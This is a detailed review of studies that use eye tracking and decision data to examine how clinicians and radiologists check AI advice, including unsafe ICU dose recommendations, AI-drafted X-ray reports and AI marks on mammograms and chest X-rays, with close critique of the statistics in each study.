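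A hospital would drop the past cases if it chose explanations by questionnaire, but keep them if it chose by gaze. Neither measure can show which explanation leads to better doses. To illustrate the gap between stated trust and reliance, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but followed it.

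The blink results are harder to interpret. Doctors blinked about 6 times a minute while looking at the paper chart, 15 while looking at the monitor or the mannequin, and 20 while looking at the AI screen. Grouped together, the chart, monitor and mannequin had a rate of 12.0 blinks a minute, compared with 23.7 for the AI areas, including the separate explanations (p = 0.002). People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so doctors may have concentrated less on the AI screen than on the chart.

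But the tasks also differed. People blink less while reading and more while talking. The chart was dense with figures, while doctors had to answer the researchers' questions when the AI screen was on. The rates for small areas are unstable, because a single blink during a three-second look equals 20 a minute. Some recorded blinks may have been tracking gaps, since the glasses had trouble finding some doctors' pupils. Blink rate also showed no clear link with how much the advice influenced doctors, so it doesn't help identify those about to follow a dangerous dose recommendation.

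### What the doctors did with the advice

The decisions are firmer evidence than the gaze data because they come from all 38 doctors and 228 scenarios. The table gives the results from Festor and colleagues.

| Response after seeing the advice | Safe advice (152 scenarios) | Unsafe advice (76 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out | 29% | 83% |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
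| Average shift in fluid dose | 80 ml/h | 40 ml/h |
| Average shift in noradrenaline dose | 0.01 mcg/kg/min | 0.08 mcg/kg/min |

The paper's abstract gives the rejection rate for unsafe advice as 92%, which includes cases where doctors did not stop the advice but asked for another opinion. Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%), asked for another opinion on about 7 without stopping them, and did neither for about 6. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the advice. But doctors had wanted help in 40% of scenarios before they saw any advice, and in 36% after they saw safe advice, so a request for help is only weak evidence that they had spotted the danger. The 83% figure is the better measure of how often doctors caught it themselves.

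Junior doctors (less than five years in intensive care) wanted another opinion far more often than senior doctors, 70% against 28%. Juniors and seniors stopped unsafe advice at similar rates, 79% and 83%. These rates cannot average to the overall 83%, so at least one figure must be slightly off, but nothing suggests a large gap between the groups. A ward where juniors use such a system at night without a senior colleague to call would lose some of the protection reflected in the 92%.

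Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe advice. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped advice at the rates in the table, they would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe recommendations and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. About 87% of the advice they stopped would then be safe. Stopping safe advice need not harm patients, because the doctor's own dose may be just as good. Competent doctors differ widely in how they treat sepsis. Among the 19 doctors with gaze recordings, a doctor's first fluid dose was on average 217 ml/h away from the group's average for the same patient.

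Doctors who reject advice may still be influenced by it. They changed at least one dose in 46% of all scenarios. Unsafe advice shifted noradrenaline by 0.08 mcg/kg/min on average, eight times as much as safe advice did, partly because the unsafe doses were far from what doctors would normally give. In one scenario where the unsafe advice clearly changed the doses, the effect was not apparent among doctors who didn't ask for help. This suggests that the doctors most influenced were also unsure, which is somewhat reassuring if help is available.

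In one of each doctor's two unsafe scenarios, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the doctor out of stopping the AI's recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, decided to stop an unsafe recommendation but then let it go ahead.

Festor and colleagues also found that, after the advice appeared, doctors whose gaze was recorded did not look significantly more at the chart, monitor or mannequin when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. The researchers saw no outward sign that doctors were trying to work out why the advice might be wrong. However, these doctors had just examined the patient and named a dose, so they may not have needed to look again. For example, a doctor who remembers that the patient's heart valves are leaking can reject a large dose of noradrenaline without checking the chart. Relying on memory would be much harder when reviewing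 an AI-drafted letter about a patient last seen a week ago.

### Did the doctors notice that something was wrong?

Doctors looked longer at unsafe advice, asked for help more often after seeing it and usually stopped it, so most of them very likely noticed something odd. The gaze result alone would be less convincing. Doctors may have reread the number because it surprised them, or they may have faced the screen for longer while they decided how to answer. The researchers compared total fixations, not fixations per minute, so the 37% difference could partly reflect this extra time.

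The design also made the errors easier to catch than they would be in ordinary work. The doctors chose a dose before they saw the advice, so a very different number stood out. The researchers then asked them directly whether they would stop the advice, which doesn't happen when a doctor signs a letter. The doctors were also under no time pressure. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses could have inflated the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped. The experiment included no borderline doses, which might have attracted less attention and passed more often.

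The gaze sample also leaned towards junior doctors. The researchers lost half of the recordings, mainly because the glasses could not detect some doctors' pupils or the calibration failed. Senior doctors made up 55% of all participants but only 32% of those with gaze data, which means that 6 of 21 senior doctors and 13 of 17 junior doctors had usable recordings. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This suggests that the losses biased the sample, although Festor and colleagues saw no evidence that they did. The eye-tracking results are therefore weak evidence about experienced intensivists.

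The study also did not show any doctor the same dangerous doses as recommendations from a human colleague, so the 17% that doctors failed to stop cannot be attributed to automation bias.

The preprint dates from July 2023, so the results are also more than three years old. The age of the technology matters little because the AI system was fictional, but doctors who have since become used to AI tools may trust them more, or may have learned where they fail. Either could change how they check advice.

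### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No direct replication of the Imperial experiment appears to have been published. Two British groups are planning related work in intensive care. The Elizabeth Blackwell Institute's *Evaluating Explainable AI for healthcare* describes preparations for an eye-tracking study of how clinicians use AI explanations. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) describes plans to simulate the decision to take a patient off breathing support, with and without AI support. The Imperial experiment had no group without AI advice, although the doctors' first doses partly served as a comparison.

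The closest support for the main gaze result comes from a study of skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists judged images of moles and melanomas with help from a real AI system. They made 14.2 fixations per image when they agreed with the system and 19.6 when they disagreed, an increase of 38%. When the system also gave explanations, the counts were 16.7 and 22.7, an increase of 36%. In some of these disagreements, the AI system was right and the dermatologist was wrong. Extra gaze may therefore be a sign of disagreement regardless of who is wrong, and a monitoring system that treated it as a sign of AI error would raise many false alarms. More experienced dermatologists also made fewer fixations, which is another reason not to apply the Imperial counts to senior doctors.

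In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied AI explanations by measuring decisions instead of gaze. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to recognise patients about to deteriorate, using three AI tools that included combinations of recommendations and explanations. With every tool, performance improved when the AI was most correct and worsened when it was most misleading, and adding explanations did not eliminate the harm.

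A different kind of explanation may help people check AI advice. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each person judged 24 X-rays with AI advice, which was wrong for six of them in ways the researchers meant to be plausible. Half the participants could open a card that named a part of the X-ray to inspect and the features to look for there, but gave no further verdict. When the advice was wrong, people with access to the card moved their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for the others. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3).

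Unlike the doctors at Imperial, these readers did return to the evidence, though the X-ray was on the same screen as the advice and they hadn't made a judgement before seeing the advice. Even so, they rejected the wrong advice only 56.5% of the time with the card and 51.2% without it, when guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. The wrong advice always came with the same X-rays, which may have been harder, and that would explain both the extra looking and the poor results. Nearly half of the participants were students. But the experiment shows that people can look back and forth between advice and evidence many times and still accept the wrong answer.

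Many of the doctors in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also missed plausible mistakes, which the AI system had actually made. When the AI suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was not displayed, doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI system in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and many of the doctors who agreed with the wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. At Imperial, where the unsafe doses were extreme and each doctor had already chosen a dose, the doctors failed to stop 17% of the dangerous advice.

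## Radiologists completing X-ray reports that AI has filled in

Unlike the intensive care doctors at Imperial, who named a dose before they saw any AI advice, a radiologist who opens a report that AI has already filled in may see the AI's answer first. The radiologist then has to compare each entry with the X-ray and correct the wrong ones. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, recorded where eight readers at University Hospital Aachen in Germany looked while they did this.

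### One set of X-rays, reported three ways

Six of the readers were residents and two were medical students. The researchers classed the students and two of the residents as novices because they had not completed their training in radiography (plain X-ray imaging). The novices had reported an average of 75 chest X-rays, and at least one had never reported any. The four more experienced residents had reported an average of about 4,500 but were not yet board-certified, so the study can't show how specialists behave.

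All eight readers reported on the same 35 X-rays of intensive care patients in three sessions at least two weeks apart. Most of the abnormalities were mild. In the first session, the readers typed reports in their own words, with keyboard shortcuts for stock phrases. In the second, they used a template with eight entries, for heart size, lung congestion and, on each side of the chest, fluid around the lung, opacities and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). They chose a grade for each entry from a drop-down list. In the third, an AI model had already chosen the grades, and the readers could keep or change them. The researchers told them that the model was a work in progress and might make mistakes.

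Every entry in the plain template started at "none" or "normal", so any entry a reader skipped went into the report as a normal finding. These starting values matched the experts' grades for 166 of the 280 entries (59%). The study therefore compares an AI draft with an all-normal draft, as well as with free text.

The X-ray filled the right half of the screen and the report filled the left. Readers could not zoom or move the X-ray. A Tobii TX300 eye tracker built into the monitor recorded gaze 300 times a second, and the researchers calibrated it before every session. They drew only two areas of interest, one for each half of the screen, so the results show how long readers looked at the report but not which entries they looked at.

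Six radiologists with an average of 6.8 years' experience had graded the same X-rays, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. The researchers measured agreement with it by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a reader matched the experts on 80% of entries and would have matched them on 50% by chance, kappa would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Khoobi and colleagues used a weighted kappa, in which each disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size. On a five-point scale, grading severe congestion as "none" is four points off, so it counts 16 times as much as a one-point error.

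### What the template changed and what the AI changed

Reporting an X-ray took 88 seconds on average with free text, 37 with the plain template and 25 with the AI-filled template. Agreement with the experts was 0.58, 0.60 and 0.71, respectively. Saccades on the X-ray fell from 205 with free text to 123 with the plain template and 97 with the AI-filled template, and fixation time on the report fell from 11 seconds to 5 and 4.

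Most of the change in speed and gaze at Aachen came from the template, which saved 51 of the 63 seconds and accounted for 82 of the 108 fewer saccades. The template also removed the typing, which keeps a reader's eyes on the text box, so radiologists' shorter time on the report doesn't necessarily mean they checked it less. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy, however, came when the AI filled in the template. In an earlier small pilot with five brain scans, Harris and colleagues found that a template slowed reporting and drew gaze from the image to the report, but their free-text reports were dictated, so there was no typing to save.

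The averages for all eight readers hide large differences between the novices and the more experienced residents.

| Average per X-ray | Readers | Free text | Plain template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting time | Novices | 114 s | 51 s | 31 s |
| | More experienced | 62 s | 24 s | 19 s |
| Agreement with experts (kappa) | Novices | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| | More experienced | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
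| Saccades on the X-ray | Novices | 291 | 183 | 123 |
| | More experienced | 120 | 64 | 71 |
| Fixation time on the X-ray | Novices | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| | More experienced | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |
| Fixation time on the report | Novices | 13.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.1 s |
| | More experienced | 9.2 s | 3.9 s | 4.2 s |

With the AI-filled template, novices agreed with the experts as closely as the more experienced residents did. The novices also looked at the X-ray for about half as long as they did with the plain template. Khoobi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two templates on any eye-tracking measure, and *Structured Reporting Improves Radiography Workflow*, a summary of the version that *Radiology* published in 2026, concludes that the AI entries did not substantially alter visual search. That conclusion seems fair for the more experienced residents.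 But with only four novices, even a halving of the time on the image can fail to reach significance, so the result is weak evidence that the novices' visual search stayed the same.

The X-ray's share of the novices' fixation time rose from 68% with free text to 74% with either template, while the time itself fell from 28 seconds to 9. The researchers also describe the novices' gaze as shifting from the report towards the X-ray, which is true only of the proportions.

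Some of the time saved may be due to practice. Readers always used the AI-filled template last, after they had seen every X-ray twice and used the same menus for a whole session. Khoobi and colleagues point out that accuracy did not improve between the first two sessions, which is good evidence that readers hadn't memorised the answers. They may still have become quicker with the menus.

The saccade counts look too high. The number of saccades should be close to the number of fixations, but the researchers report 97 saccades and only 34 fixations on the X-ray with the AI-filled template. They calculated saccades separately, from the raw data, and may have counted noise or jumps before and after pauses too short to register as fixations. The mismatch is similar in all three sessions, so the fall in saccades is probably real even if the counts are inaccurate.

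### The report's share of the time

Readers fixated on the report for an average of 11.4 of 88.1 seconds (12.9%) with free text and 3.6 of 25.0 seconds (14.4%) with the AI-filled template, so the share appears to have risen slightly although the time fell. The rounded averages, 11 of 88 seconds (12.5%) and 4 of 25 seconds (16%), show a larger rise, but more than half of that rise comes from rounding. Measured by visit duration, which also counts the saccades within each look at the report, the share fell slightly, from 19.2% to 18.4%.

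With the AI-filled template, the novices' share of time spent looking at the report fell from 12% to 10%, while the more experienced residents' share rose from 15% to 22%. These residents looked at the report for about as long as with the plain template but finished five seconds sooner, so their larger share is poor evidence that they checked the AI's entries more carefully.

Each of these shares is one average time divided by another, which gives slow readers more weight. For example, if one reader looks at the report for 20 of 100 seconds and another for 2 of 20, their shares are 20% and 10%, which average 15%. Dividing their average times instead gives 11/60, or about 18%.

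The two times also come from different measurements. Reporting time is the total for a session divided by the number of X-rays, so it includes glances at the keyboard. Fixation time includes only what the tracker captured, and the researchers accepted recordings with up to 40% of the gaze data missing. Fixations on the X-ray and the report add up to 30 of the 88 seconds with free text, and 11 of the 25 with the AI-filled template. If the tracker lost more data in one session than in another, the shares would change even if the readers behaved the same way.

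### Where the AI was wrong

Khoobi and colleagues do not report what readers did with the entries that the AI model got wrong. The gain in average accuracy can't fill this gap, because readers can also change correct entries into wrong ones:

errors in the final report = AI errors − AI errors corrected + correct entries made wrong

Two readers can have the same final accuracy even if one catches far more of the AI's errors. For example, if the AI gets 40 of 280 entries wrong, a reader who corrects 5 of them (an eighth) and makes 20 correct entries wrong finishes with 55 errors. So does a reader who corrects 30 (three quarters) and makes 45 correct entries wrong.

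The readers must have changed some of the draft's entries, because keeping them all would have given them the model's own kappa of 0.81, and they averaged 0.71. On balance, their changes moved the reports away from the experts' grades. Khoobi and colleagues suggest that readers overrode correct suggestions because they distrusted a model described as experimental. Six of the eight readers did report low trust in the model, but all eight were satisfied with the AI-filled template.

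Some of these changes may have been harmless. The model was trained on more than 120,000 X-rays graded by radiologists at the same hospital, so it may have picked up local grading habits. A reader who changes "mild" to "questionable" lowers the kappa but doesn't necessarily put a patient at risk.

Across all readers, missed findings fell from 107 with the plain template to 89 with the AI-filled one, and false findings, which readers reported but the experts had not, fell from 451 to 311. Novices missed about as many findings with the AI entries (36) as without them (37), but they reported far fewer false ones. Some of the 89 missed findings may have been missed by the AI and not added by the reader, and others may have been correctly reported by the AI and deleted by the reader. A hospital would need different remedies for these two kinds of error.

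The researchers could probably separate them without a new experiment. They have the AI's grade, the reader's final grade and the experts' grade for every entry, and comparing the three would show how often readers corrected a wrong entry. Readers made an average of 19 fixations on the AI-filled report, more than two for each of its eight short entries. They could have looked at every entry, so they may have missed errors more often because they didn't recognize them than because they skipped the text. But 19 is only an average, and some of those fixations probably went to the menus, so readers may still have skipped some entries.

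Readers also looked less at parts of the X-ray that the template didn't cover, such as the tops of the lungs. Unlike the hospital's own version, the study template had no field for pneumothorax (air that has leaked around the lung) or bone abnormalities. The accuracy score covered only the eight entries, so it is unknown whether readers would have missed such findings.

### Correcting suggestions but adding less

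In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) measured how people deal with wrong and missing suggestions in clinical text. They describe their 18 participants as clinicians, although 14 were still medical students. Participants had to mark every medical term in hospital notes and link it to the right concept in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. This takes some knowledge, since "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or mental status.

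For one part of the study, software had marked about three quarters of the terms in advance and suggested a concept for each. Participants could accept a suggestion with one click, change it, or delete it. Three participants worked without these suggestions. The researchers logged what everyone did and recorded their screens, but did not track their gaze.

Participants corrected most of the wrong concepts, and the median participant accepted 17% of them unchanged. Individual rates ranged from 8% to 58%, but participants who accepted more errors were no worse at the task when they worked without pre-filled suggestions. Many of the accepted errors looked right at a glance. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten participants accepted "persistence", a concept that means mental perseverance. Some participants also received marks on text that should have had none, and they kept a third of these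 on average. Flagging suggestions as high or low confidence made no noticeable difference.

Participants with suggestions found a median of 58% of the terms the software hadn't marked, compared with 74% for those without suggestions. The group without suggestions had only three people, but comparing participants with their own earlier work shows the same pattern. The share of these terms they found fell by an average of 12% once they had suggestions, and rose by 4% among those who still had none. Participants with suggestions didn't notice the decline, and said in the exit survey that the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to find.

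Participants with suggestions still did slightly better overall. The reference set had 449 terms, of which the software marked about 341 and missed 108. Someone with suggestions who keeps 99% of the marked terms and finds 58% of the missed ones gets roughly 400. Someone without suggestions who finds 89% and 74% of the same two groups, respectively, gets about 383. The person with suggestions has about 17 more terms in total, but about 17 fewer of those that the software missed. An overall accuracy score would show only the improvement, and this could also be true of a score for the X-ray reports at Aachen.

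Levy and colleagues couldn't tell whether participants had skipped the unmarked text or read it and decided it needed no changes. Screen recordings show that some of the fastest participants dealt with the suggestions first, then went back to scan the rest. No patient's care was at stake, so clinicians might be more careful in practice.

### Gaze on AI-written prose with known errors

No published study appears to have recorded where clinicians look in AI-written clinical prose that contains known errors. Nagendran and colleagues knew which advice was unsafe, but the advice consisted of two doses, not prose. *Automation bias in action* (2026) combines gaze data with known AI errors, but the errors were in prompts on mammograms.

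The closest comparable study of prose reports, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, did not use eye tracking. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) asked one board-certified radiologist and two residents to report 20 chest CT scans. For each scan, a reader edited either a standard template describing everything as normal or a draft written with the AI model GPT-4. The researchers had added one to three errors to half of the drafts, including invented and omitted findings.

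Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the AI drafts. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.38 clinically significant errors per report with the template (about 11 errors in 29 reports) and 0.27 with the drafts (about 8 in 30). The difference in errors was not statistically significant. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company.

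Acosta and colleagues do not report how many of the planted errors remained in the final reports, but their figures put a rough limit on the number. If half of the 30 AI-assisted reports started with planted errors, there were at least 15 such errors. About eight clinically significant errors remained across all 30 reports, including any the readers had made themselves. The readers must therefore have removed at least seven planted errors, unless the independent radiologist considered some of them too minor to count.

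The software may have helped readers catch invented findings but not missed ones, because it highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not. If the AI missed an effusion, the draft would say in unhighlighted text that there was no effusion, and readers could detect the error only by looking at the scan.

Radiologists may also check less as they get used to AI drafts. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study by Hong and colleagues in which five radiologists worked through 756 chest X-rays with AI-written reports. Their average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of reports they approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They may have learned that the reports were usually good enough, or started looking less closely at the X-rays. The study did not establish that accuracy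 had changed, and without gaze recordings we can't tell from the approvals alone which explanation is right.

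## Radiologists reading images on which AI has marked findings

When an AI system draws a box around a suspected tumour, researchers can check whether the box is in the right place, because a biopsy or a later scan often shows where the cancer was. They can then draw an area of interest around the cancer and track whether the radiologist looked at it, with or without an AI mark. This is why marks on images are the best-studied form of AI output. However, Khoobi and colleagues, who studied AI-filled X-ray reports, couldn't analyse gaze on individual lesions because their X-rays each showed several findings, and the analysis requires a single finding with a known outline.

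### Twelve radiologists and 150 mammograms

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience, from ten institutions. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, once without AI and once with a commercial system that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 1 to 100.

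| Average | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |
| Cancers recalled (sensitivity) | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Healthy women not recalled (specificity) | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Fixation time on the lesion region | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Share of breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
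| Time to first fixation on the lesion region | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without cancer. It uses the reader's full range of ratings, so it can show an improvement that the yes-or-no decision to recall a woman does not. With AI, radiologists recalled the woman in 50 more of the 900 readings with cancer and in 19 fewer of the 900 readings without cancer, but neither change was statistically significant.

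With AI, the radiologists spent a second longer looking at the lesion and covered less of the breast. Coverage is the share of the breast within 2.5 degrees of a fixation. It was only 11% even without AI, so radiologists must judge most of a breast without looking straight at it. Lower coverage is therefore weaker evidence of neglect when someone reads a mammogram than when they read a letter.

On average, the radiologists looked at the lesion no sooner with the AI marks than without them. The marks may have helped more with deciding what to do about the cancer than with finding it. They may still have helped radiologists notice some cancers they would otherwise have missed entirely, but an average can't show this.

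In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers said that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a more careful second look. This helps when the AI is right, because radiologists spend less time on healthy tissue and more on the cancer. But it does harm when the AI misses a cancer, because radiologists pay less attention to the area that contains it and the lack of a mark suggests there is nothing to find.

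The averages come mostly from cases in which the AI was right. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe, a vision scientist at Harvard, who points out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it. To measure the harm when radiologists search less of the breast, researchers need a set of images on which the AI made many mistakes.

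### When the AI is wrong about a mammogram

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when they were given wrong suggestions, though the experiment did not track their gaze. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the results by experience. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

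These falls may overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with correct advice, which may itself have raised scores. The experiment also doesn't show how the readers went wrong. They may have looked at the suspicious area and persuaded themselves that the AI's rating was right, or they may have barely searched the image after seeing the rating. The result doesn't prove that readers are more easily misled by AI than by people, either. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

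*Automation bias in action* reports where readers looked and includes a reading without AI for comparison. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system that marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

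On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to between five and six. Everyone used AI in the later round, so order could have contributed to the drop, although any memory of the cases should have helped readers find these cancers.

Gaze changed much less than detection did. On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Both rates are far below the usual three to five a second, so the researchers probably counted only some of the fixations. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes their view that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. That may be part of the explanation, but such a small drop seems unlikely to account for the loss of nearly half of the detections. The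 rate also covers the whole reading, so it can't show whether readers looked at the cancer. Some may have looked straight at it and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

Fixations also became slightly shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The researchers' abstract links this to false alarms, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* links it to missed cancers. Correct suggestions did not change how readers fixated, which is some evidence against a general effect of tiredness or practice in the later round.

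Surprisingly, on mammograms where the AI raised false alarms, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. In one example, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram for recall without AI, but only two did so with AI, which had marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Readers may have decided against recall because the AI gave a worrying spot a low score. If so, they trusted the AI's scores in these cases too, which happened to improve their decisions.

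Radiologists in a study from Milan followed deliberately incorrect recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

Whether marks help overall depends on how often the AI misses a cancer:

change in cancers found = (1 − m) × gain − m × loss

Here m is the share of cancers the AI misses, the gain is the rise in detection when it marks a cancer, and the loss is the fall when it doesn't. Suppose the loss is 32 percentage points, as in the British study, and the gain is 8 points (an invented figure). Marks then raise overall detection as long as the AI misses fewer than 8 / (8 + 32) = 20% of cancers. If it misses 10%, readers find 4 more cancers per 100. If it misses 35%, as in the British test set, they find 6 fewer per 100.

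In real screening, AI seems to help more than it harms. Sánchez summarises the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, where missed ones would tend to appear, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). The trial tested a whole way of organising screening, so these results can't be attributed to the marks alone. They are still a reason not to treat the fall from 71% to 39% as a forecast for a hospital's own patients.

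### Three radiologists and boxes on chest X-rays

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, come closer to showing how radiologists' gaze changes when a mark is missing. CAD stands for computer-aided detection. Three radiologists, with 11, 5 and 1 years of experience, read 180 chest X-rays, of which 120 showed a single nodule or mass. In the first session, they saw boxes that they believed came from an AI system. At least two weeks later, they read the same X-rays without boxes.

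The researchers had placed the boxes themselves. They boxed 96 of the 120 lesions correctly and left 24 unmarked, but put a box in the wrong place on half of the X-rays with an unmarked lesion. They also put a false box on 12 of the 60 normal X-rays. They told the radiologists that the AI had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

On the 96 X-rays where the AI's box correctly marked the lesion, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner in the session with boxes and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray as a whole. Their gaze travelled 2,076 pixels further, about 48 cm on the monitor used, and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The researchers describe this pattern as finding fast and verifying thoroughly.

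Some of the difference may be due to order. The session with boxes always came first, so radiologists may have read faster and searched less the second time because they were used to the task. The tracker also failed more often in the second session for two of them, and lost data can make a gaze path look shorter. The results may therefore not conflict with those of Gommers and colleagues, who found lower coverage with AI. The earlier arrival at the lesion is more convincing, because lack of practice doesn't easily explain why readers who were slower in every other way still reached it sooner.

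The counts below, calculated from the percentages that Matsumoto and colleagues report, show how differently the three radiologists used the boxes.

| Correct answers | Session | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions with a correct box (96) | Boxes | 80 | 95 | 82 |
| | No boxes | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| Lesions the AI missed (24) | Boxes | 17 | 2 | 13 |
| | No boxes | 14 | 16 | 11 |
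| Normal X-rays (60) | Boxes | 46 | 49 | 52 |
| | No boxes | 57 | 38 | 58 |

Radiologist 2 followed the boxes almost exactly, finding 95 of the 96 marked lesions but only 2 of the 24 unmarked ones. Without the boxes, the same radiologist found 16 of those 24. The other two radiologists found slightly more of the unmarked lesions with boxes than without. An average over all three would hide Radiologist 2's drop on unmarked lesions, and so would overall sensitivity, which for Radiologist 2 was 81% with boxes and 79% without.

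Gaze data in an appendix to the 2025 preprint by Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues suggest that Radiologist 2 did not stop searching when no box appeared. On the 12 X-rays that had a lesion but no box anywhere, Radiologist 2 took a median of 11.7 seconds in the session with boxes and 5.0 seconds in the session without. Lung coverage was also higher with boxes, at 62% compared with 41%. Yet Radiologist 2 found only 2 of the 12 lesions in the session with boxes, compared with 8 in the session without. The appendix swaps the two session labels, as a comparison with the main results shows, so the figures here are corrected.

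In the session with boxes, Radiologist 2 spent only 4.1 seconds on normal X-rays without a box. X-rays with an unmarked lesion had no box either, so something else in them, very possibly the lesion itself, must have held this radiologist's attention for longer. The radiologist still usually answered that nothing was there. In the terms that Kundel and Nodine used for missed nodules, this looks more like a failure of decision than of search. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from one person and eight usable recordings, but it fits the chest X-ray experiment by Han and colleagues, in which people often accepted wrong advice after checking it against the image.

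Radiologist 2 may have reasoned that an AI with 80% sensitivity would have marked a real lesion. But 12 of the 60 X-rays without any box had a lesion, so anyone who treated "no box" as "no lesion" would have been wrong on one in five of those X-rays.

Dwell time also does not capture microsaccades, the tiny jumps the eye makes within a fixation. *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* found that they seemed to matter for detecting nodules on chest X-rays, especially faint ones.

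### Novices before, with and after AI

Trainees may be more easily swayed by AI marks than specialists, because their own search routines are less developed. Belde, Kapaj and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation* with six novice residents and six expert chest and heart radiologists. All twelve read 50 chest X-rays first without AI, then with AI marks and confidence scores, then without AI again.

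The researchers divided the X-ray into a grid of 49 squares, wrote down the order in which each reader's gaze visited them, and measured how far the sequences differed:

difference = smallest number of edits that turns one sequence into the other / length of the longer sequence

An edit adds, removes or replaces one square. Changing the sequence A-B-C-D to A-C-D-E takes two edits, removing B and adding E, so the difference is 2 / 4 = 0.5. A reader who follows the same route every time scores close to 0, and the researchers called such reading systematic.

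Novices became markedly less systematic with AI and remained so after it was removed. The six experts showed no significant change. The study could have missed a moderate change in so small a group, but the difference between novices and experts was statistically significant.

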